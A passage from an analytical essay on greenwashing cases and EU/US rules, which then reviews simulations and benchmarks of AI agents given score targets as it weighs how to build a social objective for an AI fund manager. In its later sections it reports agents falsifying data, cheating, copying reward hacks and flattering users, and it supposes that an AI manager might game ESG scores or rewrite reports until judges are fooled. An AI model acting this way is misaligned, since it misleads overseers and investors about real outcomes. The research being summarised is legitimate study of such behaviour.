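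The Australian case against Vanguard is much better documented. Vanguard's Australian company launched an "ethically conscious" bond fund in August 2018. The fund tracked an index that Bloomberg designed at Vanguard's request, and MSCI did the ESG screening. Vanguard claimed in a press release that this screening covered every bond in the index and removed those that broke the ESG criteria. On its website and in its formal disclosure documents, Vanguard limited the claim to bonds issued by companies.

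Both versions were false. The Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Vanguard Investments Australia Ltd (No 2)* (2024) gives the share of the fund that nobody had screened by February 2021:

| Part of the fund | Unscreened share, by market value |
|---|---|
| Whole fund | 74% |
| Bonds backed by pools of loans or other assets | 81.6% |
| Bonds from government-related bodies | 56.3% |
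| Company bonds | 6.4% |

The whole-fund figure is so high because the screen did not cover government debt. The gaps among company bonds were harder to spot. MSCI generally researched only listed companies. If several companies shared a stock exchange code, it researched the one with the most debt and applied the result to the others. From July 2020, the fossil fuel screen also missed companies that earned money from transporting or exploring for thermal coal. The fund held at least 23 securities from 12 issuers that broke its criteria.

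In 2019 a potential investor asked why the fund owned bonds that seemed linked to fossil fuels. Bloomberg explained that the index accepted issuers that MSCI had not rated. MSCI's own ratings, by contrast, count missing information against a company. If unrated companies count as clean, an AI manager can make its portfolio look better by buying them.

Some Vanguard staff knew about the main gap before the launch. In July 2018, MSCI told a senior manager that the screen did not apply to government bonds. In August, a certification body warned that the screen covered only 15–16% of the fund. A Vanguard analyst replied that the figure was 48%, although it was about 26% in 2021. In October, the manager and the analyst pressed Bloomberg to correct a fact sheet that wrongly described government bonds as screened. Two months later, the manager repeated the false claim in an interview and a presentation.

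Justice O'Bryan found that Vanguard had shown reckless disregard for accuracy in the press release, interview and presentation, and inferred that it had put promoting the fund ahead of accuracy. He did not find that it had been reckless in the formal documents, because it had taken more care with them. ASIC and Vanguard agreed that the company had not meant to break the law.

Vanguard discovered the errors itself. Its head of risk learned of them on 15 February 2021, and Vanguard suspended trading in the fund's exchange-traded units that day and reported itself to ASIC. One team understood the index and a different team maintained the disclosure documents, and the company had no formal rule for when to pass such problems on.

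ASIC asked for a penalty of A$21.6 million, and Vanguard suggested A$9–11.25 million. The judge set the penalty at A$12.9 million and ordered Vanguard to display a notice of its misconduct on its website for a year. ASIC (2024) called this the highest penalty yet for greenwashing.

The fund earned about A$3.35 million in revenue from 2018 to 2022, so the penalty was almost four times as large. A manager who expected to earn that much from a false claim and pay that penalty if caught would still gain on average if the chance of getting caught was below about 26%. Vanguard's actual gain is harder to estimate, because it lost money on the fund every year, but its reputation for ethical investing may have helped its other business.

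### A false statement, not environmental harm

In ASIC's case against Vanguard, the harm to investors was the lost opportunity to invest according to their values. ASIC did not argue that they had lost money, and it did not have to show that Vanguard's unscreened bonds had funded any pollution.

Vanguard argued that its claims could not have mattered much to investors, because withdrawals had not risen noticeably after it corrected the claims. The judge rejected this argument because a decision to sell also depends on tax and on how the fund has performed since the purchase.

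Nearly all of the cases in the table punished a misleading statement, although the SEC penalised Goldman Sachs for failing to adopt and follow proper procedures. The cases were much easier to prove because none required proof of environmental harm. A regulator can show that a statement is false by comparing it with the firm's records. Proving that an investment caused pollution would require an estimate of what the company that received the money would have done without it, and economists disagree about that.

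A firm can comply with greenwashing law by correcting its disclosures without changing its investments. In the Vanguard case, the court treated the misconduct as ending on 17 February 2021, when the company published a corrected disclosure document. The court's orders did not require Vanguard to sell any bonds.

The law also does little about accurate claims that describe actions with no benefit, such as a fund's truthful report that it cut its portfolio's emissions by selling a polluter. Conversely, a fund that wrongly claims to own no coal companies could face a penalty even if it had persuaded those companies to close their dirtiest plants. A fund with no penalties may have told the truth or escaped attention, and either way its record doesn't show whether it helped the environment.

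### Allianz and the other disputes of 2026

BEUC, a federation of European consumer groups, made a broader accusation against the insurer Allianz on 26 November 2026. *Consumer groups ask Allianz to address misleading green claims* reports that more than 75% of the Allianz sustainable investment funds BEUC analysed exposed customers to investments in maintaining or expanding fossil fuels. BEUC thinks this could be misleading under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a general consumer law.

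Allianz is reviewing BEUC's allegations and "so far find[s] them unfounded", according to Sustainability Online's *Allianz disputes consumer group's claims on fossil fuel-linked investments* (2026). Allianz also argues that BEUC is distorting consumer protection law and may itself mislead customers. The two sides are in talks.

The 75% is a share of funds, not of money, so it does not measure how much of a customer's savings went into fossil fuels. BEUC's members gathered evidence in Spain, Lithuania, Sweden and Hungary, and found no apparent misleading claims in Lithuania.

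The dispute is partly about what a company promises when it calls a fund "sustainable". WisdomTree had listed what its funds would avoid, so the SEC could check their holdings against the list. BEUC complains that the EU's current fund rules let green products invest in coal mining or oil drilling. Allianz could therefore have followed the fund rules and still have misled an ordinary customer, who may expect a sustainable fund to contain no oil companies. No court has ruled on this in the Allianz dispute.

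Consumer and environmental groups started several other disputes that became public or reached a result in 2026:

- A Swiss consumer foundation reported finding oil, gas and coal investments in large banks' sustainability funds (Stiftung für Konsumentenschutz's *«Nachhaltigkeits»-Fonds der grossen Banken investieren in Erdöl-, Gas- und Kohleindustrie*).
- BEUC and 12 of its members complained to the European Commission and consumer authorities about green claims by ENGIE, Eni Plenitude, Shell and TotalEnergies (BEUC's *Consumer groups file greenwashing complaint against ENGIE, Eni Plenitude, Shell, and TotalEnergies* (2026)).
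- Danone agreed to change some of its labels, after Coca-Cola and Nestlé had made similar commitments. BEUC had complained in 2023 about their recycling claims for bottled water (BEUC's *Danone, Nestlé and Coca-Cola commit to address greenwashing*).
- A German court banned a trade association from advertising oil heating as fit for the future (Deutsche Umwelthilfe's *Umweltlügen von Wirtschaftsverband gestoppt*).

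The companies in the bottled-water complaint agreed to change what they said about their bottles, and the last commitment came more than two years after the complaint.

### The rules in late 2026

The EU is replacing the fund rules that BEUC criticises. Since 2021, its Sustainable Finance Disclosure Regulation has required managers to disclose how they deal with ESG risks and harmful effects. The EU's member states and the European Parliament reached a political agreement on a revision on 19 November 2026. It creates three categories of fund, described in Sustainability Online's *EU reaches agreement on new sustainability disclosure rules for financial products* (2026) and Anadolu Ajansı's *AB, finansal ürünlerde sürdürülebilirlik kurallarını sadeleştirecek* (2026):

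| Category | What the fund invests in |
|---|---|
| Sustainable | Investments that contribute to sustainability goals |
| Transition | Companies or projects with a credible path away from unsustainable activities |
| ESG basics | Investments that take account of ESG criteria but do not qualify for the other categories |

At least 70% of a fund's investments must fit its category's strategy, and the fund must exclude certain harmful activities. The rules will apply two years after their official publication, according to Haberler's *AB, finansal ürünler için üç sürdürülebilirlik kategorisinde anlaştı* (2026), so they cannot take effect before late 2028.

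The main dispute is over the transition category. BEUC complains that the agreed version still allows companies to expand fossil fuel production. Under a parliamentary committee's version from September, a company with plans to expand fossil fuels could qualify if it planned to cut its emissions, put at least 20% of its capital spending into activities on the EU's official green list, and spent more on those activities than on the expansion, according to Eurosif (2026), an association for sustainable finance. Under that test, an oil company that invests €10 billion a year could put €2 billion into wind farms, €1.9 billion into new oil fields and the rest into its existing ones. Eurosif would prefer a test of a company's whole strategy and whether it is carrying out a credible plan.

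Eurosif also noted that neither the committee nor the member states had proposed specific criteria for funds with social goals. A public fund that wanted to improve working conditions could not have taken ready-made social criteria from either proposal.

The EU's law on ESG raters has applied since July 2026. Raters need authorisation from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), must disclose their methods and must manage conflicts of interest, such as advising the companies they rate. The law does not prescribe what a good company is or how to measure it, so raters can still disagree, but investors should find it easier to see why.

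Since 27 September 2026, EU consumer rules have banned vague, unsupported environmental claims and sustainability labels without proper certification. Sellers can no longer use carbon offsets to justify calling a product climate neutral. Promises about future environmental performance need a detailed plan and regular checks by an independent expert. These rules cover what companies tell consumers, so they would not stop a company from buying cheap offsets to improve how a rater or an AI manager scores it.

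ESMA has also issued guidance on claims about impact and transition. Impact claims are especially hard to check because they concern what an investment changed, not just what a fund owns. Linklaters' *German fund company sued for greenwashing* describes an earlier German case in which a consumer association sued a fund company over its website. The site gave precise figures for an investment's "possible positive effects", including €1,145 for the health sector, with a footnote explaining that they were estimates.

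The United States has moved in the other direction. The SEC disbanded its climate and ESG enforcement team in 2024, and in 2025 it withdrew a proposal for standard disclosures by ESG funds. But the general laws it used to charge DWS, which forbid investment advisers to mislead their clients, remain in force, so the SEC could bring similar cases without new rules.

### Greenwashing that nobody detects

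The number of cases is a poor measure of how common greenwashing is. If a regulator catches 10 of 100 greenwashing funds one year, then has fewer investigators and catches 5 of 200 the next, cases halve even though the number of greenwashing funds has doubled. If US cases become rarer, the cause could be the SEC's change of priorities rather than less greenwashing.

Detection also depends on chance and on people inside the firm. The DWS case followed allegations by a former executive, and Vanguard reported itself. A similar firm with no whistleblower and a less careful head of risk might never appear in the record of cases. An opinion article in Börsen-Zeitung, *DWS was not the only one to lay it on too thick*, argues that DWS deserved its fine, but that other firms exaggerated too and the repeated raids were excessive.

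Specific claims are more likely than vague ones to lead to a case, because investigators can check them. A fund that promises to own no tobacco companies takes a greater legal risk than one that promises to "invest responsibly". The cases may therefore overrepresent firms that made clear promises. To estimate how common greenwashing is, researchers would have to check a random sample of funds, including those that nobody has complained about.

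Penalties do not measure the scale of the harm, because regulators in different countries work under different laws and also consider cooperation and the size of the firm. DWS's German fine was about 18 times BNY Mellon's penalty, but DWS did not necessarily do 18 times as much damage.

### Whether enforcement makes firms say less

Critics of enforcement worry that it leads honest firms to keep quiet about good work, because saying nothing avoids the risk of making a false claim. This silence is often called greenhushing. Lyon and Maxwell's model predicted a similar effect when activists punish selective disclosure.

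An honest firm faces more legal risk when its claim is harder to get right. Suppose a manager earns an extra $1 million by advertising a fund's ethical screen, and a penalty for a false claim would cost it $10 million on average. In a simple share fund, the chance that a data error leads to a penalty might be 2%. The expected cost is then $200,000, so the manager keeps the claim. In a complicated bond fund, the chance might be 15%. The expected cost is then $1.5 million, so the manager drops the claim even if the screen works for nearly every bond.

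Courts can reduce this problem by treating careful mistakes more leniently than careless ones. Justice O'Bryan did so when he distinguished Vanguard's formal documents from its press release. He also counted the company's cooperation in its favour. A manager can also reduce the risk by checking its claims or wording them more narrowly. Vanguard could have advertised a fund that screened most of its company bonds, though fewer people might have bought it.

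Fewer ESG claims can also be an improvement. After ESMA restricted the use of ESG terms in fund names, many European funds dropped them. Customers lose nothing of value when a fund full of oil companies stops calling itself sustainable, but they do lose something when a fund with a good screen stops describing it. The number of name changes does not show which happened more often.

Vague claims by dishonest firms can also make honest claims less valuable. More than 40% of consumers in a 2025 BEUC survey would consider investing sustainably, but almost a third were unsure, mainly because they distrusted green claims. If enforcement made the remaining claims more believable, honest firms might have more reason to make green claims.

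Fixed thresholds create a similar difficulty. Under the new EU categories, a fund with 69% of its money in qualifying investments misses the 70% threshold, although it is almost as green as one that just meets it. Danwatch's *Dansk finanslobby vil lempe EU-regler for grøn reklame* (2026) reports that the lobby group Finans Danmark wants to let funds use green messages in advertisements even if they do not meet the legal requirements for sustainable investments. This would let the 69% fund advertise its green investments, but funds with a much smaller share of them could also advertise as green.

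Another way to limit silence is to require disclosure whether or not a firm makes green claims, as the US does for toxic releases. The European Parliament committee instead proposed letting some funds sold only to professional investors opt out of the disclosure rules if they avoided sustainability terms in their names and marketing. Professional investors can refuse to buy a fund that discloses too little, but citizens could not take their money out of a public fund that stopped disclosing, so they would depend on a legal duty to publish.

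## Simulations and experiments with AI agents given a target

Regulators see only the greenwashing that somebody detects. In a simulation, researchers can record every choice, including how much each company spends on looking green, and rerun the same period under different rules. However, a simulated economy contains only what its designers put into it.

### Companies and investors that learn

*InvestESG* (Hou, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) simulates an economy from 2021 to 2120. It normally has five companies with $10 trillion each and three investors with $16 trillion each. Every year, each company decides what share of its capital to spend on mitigation (cutting emissions) and what share on greenwashing. Investors see the companies' ESG scores and choose which ones to hold.

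The chance of at least one bout of extreme heat, rain or drought in a year starts at 48% and reaches 97% by 2100 if nobody cuts emissions. Each event destroys part of the companies' capital. Mitigation slows the rise in risk for everyone, but only the company that mitigates pays for it.

A company's score is

score = mitigation + β × greenwashing

which is the formula from the two-action model, with β above 1 so that greenwashing is the cheaper way to gain points. Companies care only about profit. An investor's reward is its return plus α (alpha) times the average score of its holdings, so it has the same form as the fund's objective, J = R + λS.

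Hou and colleagues first gave the companies fixed strategies. When companies could not greenwash and all three investors cared overwhelmingly about scores, mitigation was always the more profitable choice. This was no longer true once companies could greenwash, because greenwashers could attract the same investors for less money. A company that spends 0.5% of its capital on mitigation scores 0.5, but with β at 2, a company that spends 0.3% on greenwashing scores 0.6. In another test, one company only mitigated and another only greenwashed, and the green investors favoured the greenwasher.

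The result changed when every company and investor learned its own strategy by trial and error, over 30,000 repetitions of the century. The companies tried mitigation and greenwashing about equally at first, but soon dropped greenwashing, even with β at 20. Climate risk was about the same as when greenwashing was impossible. Hou and colleagues conclude that greenwashing is less of a problem than they had expected.

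They think the order in which the agents learned explains this. Early in training, investors had not yet learned that high scores increased their reward, so greenwashing cost money and attracted no investment. Mitigation attracted none either, but it reduced climate damage. Companies had therefore abandoned greenwashing by the time investors began to respond to scores.

That is not very reassuring for a real fund. Some investors already reward companies for high scores, and an AI manager's objective would include S from the first day, so companies would benefit from greenwashing immediately.

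The simulated companies may also have missed a profitable strategy. With β at 20, a company that spends 0.5% of its capital on mitigation could get the same score by spending 0.025% on greenwashing, and it would lose only its own share of the climate benefit. Agents trained this way tend to experiment less as training goes on, so they may never have tried greenwashing again once it would have worked, though a more capable learner might.

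An extra experiment supports this result. When the damage from each climate event was random, companies greenwashed more to attract investment quickly. Hou and colleagues suggest that randomness makes the long-term benefits of mitigation harder to learn. Real climate damage is very uncertain, so this version may be more realistic. But nobody in the simulation exposes greenwashers, which removes a deterrent that real companies face. The main results are also averages of only three training runs.

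Information about climate risk had a surprisingly large effect. With no investors and no greenwashing, telling companies the current risk reduced the final risk to about 0.7, similar to the result when scores were published and investors gave them a weight of 1. A fund that owned every company would have a further advantage, because damage that one company caused to another would reduce the fund's own return, so R would already include part of the social goal.

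### Trading agents with an ESG score in their reward

Other researchers have trained agents to trade real shares with an ESG score as part of the reward. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for ESG financial portfolio management*, Garrido-Merchán, Mora-Figueroa Cruz-Guzmán and Coronado Vaca (2023) gave their agent a grant when its portfolio had a better Bloomberg ESG score than the index and taxed it when the score was worse.

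Suppose the index averages 5 out of 10, the portfolio averages 7 and the weight on ESG is 1. The grant is then (7 − 5) ÷ (10 − 5) = 40% of the size of the day's return. A gain of 1% counts as 1.4%, and a loss of 1% counts as 0.6%.

Agents with the ESG reward earned about as much as agents without it on the Dow Jones and Nasdaq-100 indices between July 2020 and October 2021. On Spain's IBEX 35, they earned 8.6%, compared with 10.8% for agents without the reward. These returns appear to include the grants and taxes, so it is unclear how much the shares themselves earned. Garrido-Merchán and colleagues report return and risk, but not the portfolios' ESG scores or what the companies did.

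Dispoto, Restelli and Ventre (2026), in *Eliciting ESG Preferences for Reinforcement Learning-Based Portfolio Optimization*, used three raters' scores instead of one. Their agent traded shares in ten large US companies and earned a reward for its Sharpe ratio (return relative to risk) and for each rater's score. They invented the ratings because real historical ones are expensive. Their three raters weight environmental, social and governance issues differently, but Berg and colleagues found that weights explain little of the disagreement between real raters.

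They also tried to avoid asking a manager for a value of λ. Instead, the manager chooses between pairs of portfolios, and the system infers which weights would produce a portfolio the manager would like. Language models played the managers, instructed to act like professionals from Europe, Asia, America or Texas. Compared with the portfolios of an agent that pursued only the Sharpe ratio, the chosen portfolios had scores 10% to 58% higher and slightly lower Sharpe ratios.

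The largest gain was in the third rater's score under the European manager, although that score had a weight of zero in the objective. The agent was mostly pursuing the second rater's score, and the two scores tend to move together. The weights in an objective can therefore be a poor guide to which scores will rise. The managers saw only Sharpe ratios and ESG scores, so their choices show how much return they would give up for a better score but not how much they would give up for less pollution.

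A review, *AI-Powered Sustainable Finance* (2026), describes similar work that tunes trading agents to maximise return and ESG score while minimising risk. Outcomes would be difficult to measure in such studies because the agents train on past prices, and their purchases can't change what companies did. An agent can raise its score only by holding different companies. These studies can show how much return an agent gives up for a higher score, but not whether companies would respond by improving their conduct or their paperwork.

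### Targets that conflict with the rules

A trading agent can only pick shares, but an AI manager built on a language model could also write reports and edit records, which gives it more ways to reach a target.

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 40 simulated workplace tasks, called ODCV-Bench. Nineteen involve healthcare or drug trials, and four involve finance. Each task gives the agent a role, a set of ethical, legal or safety rules, and a numerical target that conflicts with them. Some of the automatic checks are deliberately weak. For example, a check may confirm that a safety log exists without testing whether its contents are genuine, much as a disclosure indicator does.

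In one version of each task, the agent is required to achieve the result, while in the other the instructions only mention that a good result brings some benefit. Four AI judges rated each run, and the table shows the share of runs with a deliberate violation, such as falsifying data.

| Model | Target rewarded | Target demanded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.8% | 16.7% |
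| GPT-5.5 | 25.0% | 17.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 27.5% | 22.5% |
| Qwen3.6 Max Preview | 27.5% | 30.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 22.5% | 35.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 30.0% | 37.5% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 30.8% | 41.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 27.5% | 45.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.5% | 45.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.0% | 42.5% |
| Grok 4.20 | 56.4% | 69.2% |

Across all the pairs with a valid result in both versions, models broke the rules only slightly less often when meeting the target brought a benefit (about 29% of runs) than when the instructions demanded it (34%). The fund's objective is closer to the first case, because it rewards a higher S without requiring any particular level.

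When Li and colleagues later had the models evaluate their own runs, the models classified between 61% and 96% of their violations as unethical, so ignorance of the rules doesn't explain most of them.

Behaviour also depended heavily on the setting. Models manipulated data in 67% of runs when preparing a journal article, but in under 5% when doing nearly the same analysis for a government grant renewal. A model that behaves well as a research assistant might therefore behave differently as a fund manager. Claude Opus 4.7's clean record covers only 40 tasks, which is too few to rule out a true rate of nearly 9% on tasks like these.

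The violation rate fell in the newer versions of five of the nine model families and rose in the other four. The clearest increases were from 6% to 21% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5, and from 40% to 63% between Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.20.

### Cheating when nobody has listed what is forbidden

A fund's owners could not list every way to raise an ESG score without improving anything, so they would expect the AI manager to understand what they wanted. *CHEATBENCH* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents treat unstated expectations of this kind. Its tasks range from mathematical research to board games. In each task, the context makes it clear that the agent should do its own work, but the agent has an opportunity to cheat, such as access to somebody else's answers.

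| Agent | Overall cheating rate | Professional knowledge work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 0% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39% | 45% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47% | 55% |
| Kimi K3 | 70% | 94% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 72% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 75% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 40% |
| Grok 4.7 | 78% | 55% |

The overall cheating rate is an average across ten categories, and the rates vary widely between them. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in every knowledge-work task (preparing documents for clients) but in only 2% of board games. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest overall rate but still cheated in 62% of the mathematical research tasks.

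Telling agents not to cheat, or to submit only original work, often reduced cheating but did not reliably prevent it. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more when given the instruction about original work. Agents that suspected their honesty was being tested cheated no less than the others. The software that connects a model to its tools also affected cheating. Muse Spark 1.3's average cheating rate, excluding one category, rose from 42% to 97% when Phan and colleagues replaced the software made by the model's developer with a general-purpose alternative. A fund that tested a model with one version of this software and ran it with another could learn very little from the test.

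Two older models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, cheated less on matched tasks. They found fewer opportunities to cheat and took fewer of those they found. Finding opportunities is part of being good at a task, so a more capable AI manager would probably notice more ways to raise S with little effort.

### How cheating spreads between agents

One AI manager might run thousands of companies through many agents that share files. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied what happens when agents can see one another's work. Across 17 experiments, 20,111 agents each had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test that only forbidden code could pass. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault.

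In an experiment with AI coding agents, 7% cheated when working alone, while 33% of those in teams cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. Most of the difference came from a sentence in the instructions saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When agents working alone were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who were not given it. An ESG rater's published method gives an AI fund manager similar information about what will be accepted.

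Seeing a teammate's successful cheat had an even larger effect:

| Model | No accepted cheat in view | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Its results on mathematical research tasks suggest that it doesn't show the same restraint in every kind of work.

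Some agents copied cheats that had already been caught. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the shared record also cheated. Adding a note that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%, but the record still showed agents a method that passed the test.

Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came before the cheat was accepted. After one agent cheated, 61 of 80 others did the same. That number fell to 12 with one warning and to 2 with two warnings. But when the record already labelled the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

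Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each could see the work of six neighbours. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. But on the next problem, every agent followed the rule.

In a fund, the equivalent would be a policy that raised one company's score without changing its conduct. Other agents could find it in the shared files and adapt it for their own companies. The experiments probably exaggerate how quickly such a policy would spread, since Vaid usually planted the first cheat and honest code could never pass the test. But the cheat was explicitly forbidden in the experiments, whereas a policy like this might not break any rule.

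### Language models as judges of companies

Norway's fund already uses language models to look for social and environmental risks, and a public fund could also use them to produce S. The models' judgements would then depend partly on assumptions about ESG already built into them.

In *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models*, Li and Yu (2025) gave ten models two surveys that human investors had answered. The first two rows below compare the models with professional fund managers, and the last two with ordinary US investors.

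| Question | Humans | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Financial importance of environmental and social issues, from 0 to 4 | 2.29 | 2.84 |
| Financial importance of greenhouse gas emissions, from 0 to 4 | 2.50 | 3.41 |
| Expected annual return of an ESG portfolio | 5.20% | 6.60% |
| Expected annual return of the US stock market | 7.13% | 6.80% |

The models' estimate of the cost of ESG investing is about 0.2 percentage points of return a year, while the ordinary investors' estimate is about 1.9. For a $1 trillion fund, those come to $2 billion and $19 billion a year. The survey doesn't show which estimate is right, but a fund that relied on a model to choose λ would be relying on the model's estimate.

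Using several models would not help much, because their forecasts are largely similar and averaging them would not remove a shared mistake, as is also true of ratings. The standard deviation of the models' return forecasts was under one percentage point, compared with four to five among the human investors.

These beliefs may already affect investment advice. Li and Yu examined more than 36,000 reports by stock analysts from 2023 and 2024 and used software to detect AI-written text. After analysts began to use AI, they became more optimistic about companies with high ESG scores and slightly less optimistic about those with low scores. Analysts chose when to adopt AI, so other changes in how they worked could explain part of the shift.

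An AI judge might also favour whoever is asking. One CheatBench category measures how far agents shift a probability estimate towards the user's opinion or investment interests. The shifts ranged from 9% to 35% of the largest possible shift. A judge working for a fund that profits from higher scores could face similar pressure, even if nobody told it to score generously.

To detect greenwashing in company reports, Braun, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Language Models for Robust Greenwashing Detection*, trained models to identify the topic of a sustainability claim and decide whether it describes something the company has done, something it plans to do, or nothing definite. They measured performance with an F1 score, which falls with both missed claims and false alarms and is 100 when every answer is correct.

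A model called T5 scored about 65 on topics it had seen in training, but only 45 on new ones. An improved training method raised these scores to 68 and 49. Some much larger models did no better on new topics. A company could therefore make its claims harder to classify by writing about new topics, without changing its conduct. These models are several years old, and current ones may do much better.

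Even a model that read reports better could not tell from the wording alone whether a claim was true. "We have fitted filters at all our plants" describes a completed action whether or not the filters exist. Braun and colleagues test whether models understand the wording of a claim, but checking its truth requires outside evidence such as pollution records. An AI manager that controlled the companies could also rewrite their reports until the judge classified every claim as a completed action.

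### How closely the tests resemble running a fund

ODCV-Bench and CheatBench put agents in situations designed to make cheating tempting, so the cheating rates they report do not measure how often agents cheat in ordinary work. However, ESG scores offer easy opportunities to cheat without researchers creating them, such as the haulier's two pledges.

The tests with language models mostly count dishonest acts, such as falsifying data or using somebody else's answers. A model with a perfect record on ODCV-Bench might still raise S through truthful policies, legal carbon offsets and sales of polluting plants, because nobody had prohibited them. CheatBench comes closer to testing such cases because it relies on implied expectations, but a person can still see the boundary fairly easily.

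The time scale also differs. An ODCV-Bench task ends after 50 steps, and the agents in Vaid's networks worked on a problem for five rounds. These agents read about their target in an instruction and did not train on it during the experiment. An AI manager trained on J, or allowed to learn from years of results, would have far more chances to discover which actions raise S. InvestESG includes long training and covers a long period, but its companies choose only how to divide their spending, so they cannot draft a policy or persuade a rater.

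None of the agents had as much power over its overseers and raters as the AI manager might have, so the tests were too mild in one respect. However, a real fund would also face scrutiny from auditors, courts and journalists.

A closer test would put language models in charge of simulated companies, with investors who reward scores from the start. The simulation would record injuries and pollution, but the models' reward would depend only on return and the published score. Researchers could then raise λ and see whether injuries and pollution fell as the score rose. They could build much of this from InvestESG by replacing its simple companies with language models and letting them write the reports that determine their scores.

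## Ways to write a social term for an AI manager, tested against the record

Until somebody runs such a test, designers have to judge each version of S by what companies and fund managers have done and by how AI models behave in training. No AI system has managed most of an economy, so any conclusion about the fund drawn from that record is an inference.

### One rater's score

The easiest social term to build is an average of one rater's scores, weighted by the size of the fund's stake in each company, because the rater already covers thousands of companies. This design also has the worst record. Scores on a criterion rose in the month that Sustainalytics gave it more weight, and companies that sold polluting plants gained higher ratings while the plants kept polluting. In the design's favour, some heavy emitters cut their own emissions after a downgrade, but these were companies that outsiders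 were watching closely.

A fund this large would in effect turn its chosen rater into the national standard. Berg and colleagues oppose standardised ratings because standardisation would fix an imperfect measure in place, invite manipulation and discourage research into better measures.

A weighted average lets companies trade one harm for another, which a different formula could prevent. Berg and colleagues argue that a non-linear rule would be closer to what most people want. The simplest such rule counts only the lowest theme score. Under it, the haulier whose safety score fell from 3 to 2 while two pledges raised its other scores to 4 would drop to 2 overall, instead of staying at 3. But a company with one bad theme would gain nothing by improving the others, and the lowest of several noisy scores is often just the one with the largest downward error.

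### An average of raters

Averaging deals well with noise. The six raters that Berg and colleagues compared had an average correlation of 0.54. Suppose each rating consists of a part that all six share and an independent error. Then 54% of the variation is shared and 46% is error. Averaging k raters leaves the shared part alone and divides the variance of the error by k. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average, meaning the share of its variation that is not independent error:

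reliability = kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

where r is the correlation between raters. For six raters, that is 3.24 ÷ 3.70, or about 0.88. If a company scores 2 points above average on a standardised scale, the shared part accounts for about 1.1 of those points with one rater and 1.75 with six.

The shared part contains some real information. When Berg and colleagues corrected ratings for noise, the link between ratings and stock returns more than doubled. But a link to returns is weak evidence of how companies behave, and the shared part includes anything all the raters have read, true or false. Suppose, for illustration, that two-thirds of the shared part reflects what companies promise, one-third reflects how they behave, and the two are unrelated.

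| Share of the score's variation | One rater | Average of six | Unlimited raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies' conduct | 18% | 29% | 33% |
| Companies' promises | 36% | 58% | 67% |
| Independent error | 46% | 12% | 0% |

The average is a much cleaner measure, but it mainly measures companies' promises. The real split between promises and performance could be worse, since Bams and van der Kroft found that Refinitiv's ratings rose with promises and fell slightly with performance.

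Averaging six raters weakens tricks that fool only one of them. Such a trick raises S by a sixth as much as it would if the fund used that rater alone, so the manager has less reason to use it. Averaging doesn't weaken the effect of a pledge that all six raters reward.

A fund should also choose the six raters carefully, because averaging raters who specialise in different topics hides what each one found. Azarmsa and Shapiro warn that pushing raters towards common data sources may raise correlations while reducing what investors learn. Six raters with a correlation of 0.8 would have a combined reliability of 0.96, but the easiest way for them to reach that correlation would be to copy one another.

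### Several AI judges instead of one

AI developers have a similar problem, because they often train one model on scores that another model gives it. Several studies have tested whether a panel of judges is harder to fool. The usual measure of a panel's worth is

effective number of judges = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ (rho) is the average correlation between their errors. If the errors are unrelated, nine judges count as nine. If they are identical, nine count as one.

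Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another. The test used 1,000 pairs of sentences, each with answers from 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Even an unlimited number of similar models would be equivalent to only about 2.6.

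The panel's majority agreed with the human majority on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single model on 71.8%. Nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. Some of the models, such as GPT-4o, are now old, and newer ones may share more or fewer errors.

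Nobody knows ρ for ESG raters, because measuring it would require knowing how good the companies really are. If it were also 0.39, six raters would provide about as much information as two independent ones.

The raters' scores alone cannot show whether the raters are right, however many there are. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that an error common to all the judges cannot be detected from their scores. If six raters give the haulier 4 for safety, it may deserve a 4, or it may deserve a 2 and all six may have read the same false report. Only evidence from outside the panel can distinguish the two cases.

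Afrin and Shihab also calculate a limit on how far the remaining errors can inflate the winning score when a manager picks the best-scoring of K options. The limit grows with the square root of the logarithm of K, so searching 10,000 options instead of 100 raises it by only 41%. This is fairly reassuring, but it assumes that enormous errors are very rare and that the judges stay equally accurate as the search adapts to their scores. A manager that learns for years what its raters reward could make the second assumption false.

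In one of their tests, a weak model made 32 attempts at each school maths problem, getting about 3% of them right, and judges chose among the attempts. Choosing by the average score of five judges gave a correct attempt on 10% of problems, while a perfect judge would have found one on about 37%. Panels of five beat single judges by about three percentage points, and no other way of combining the scores clearly beat the plain average.

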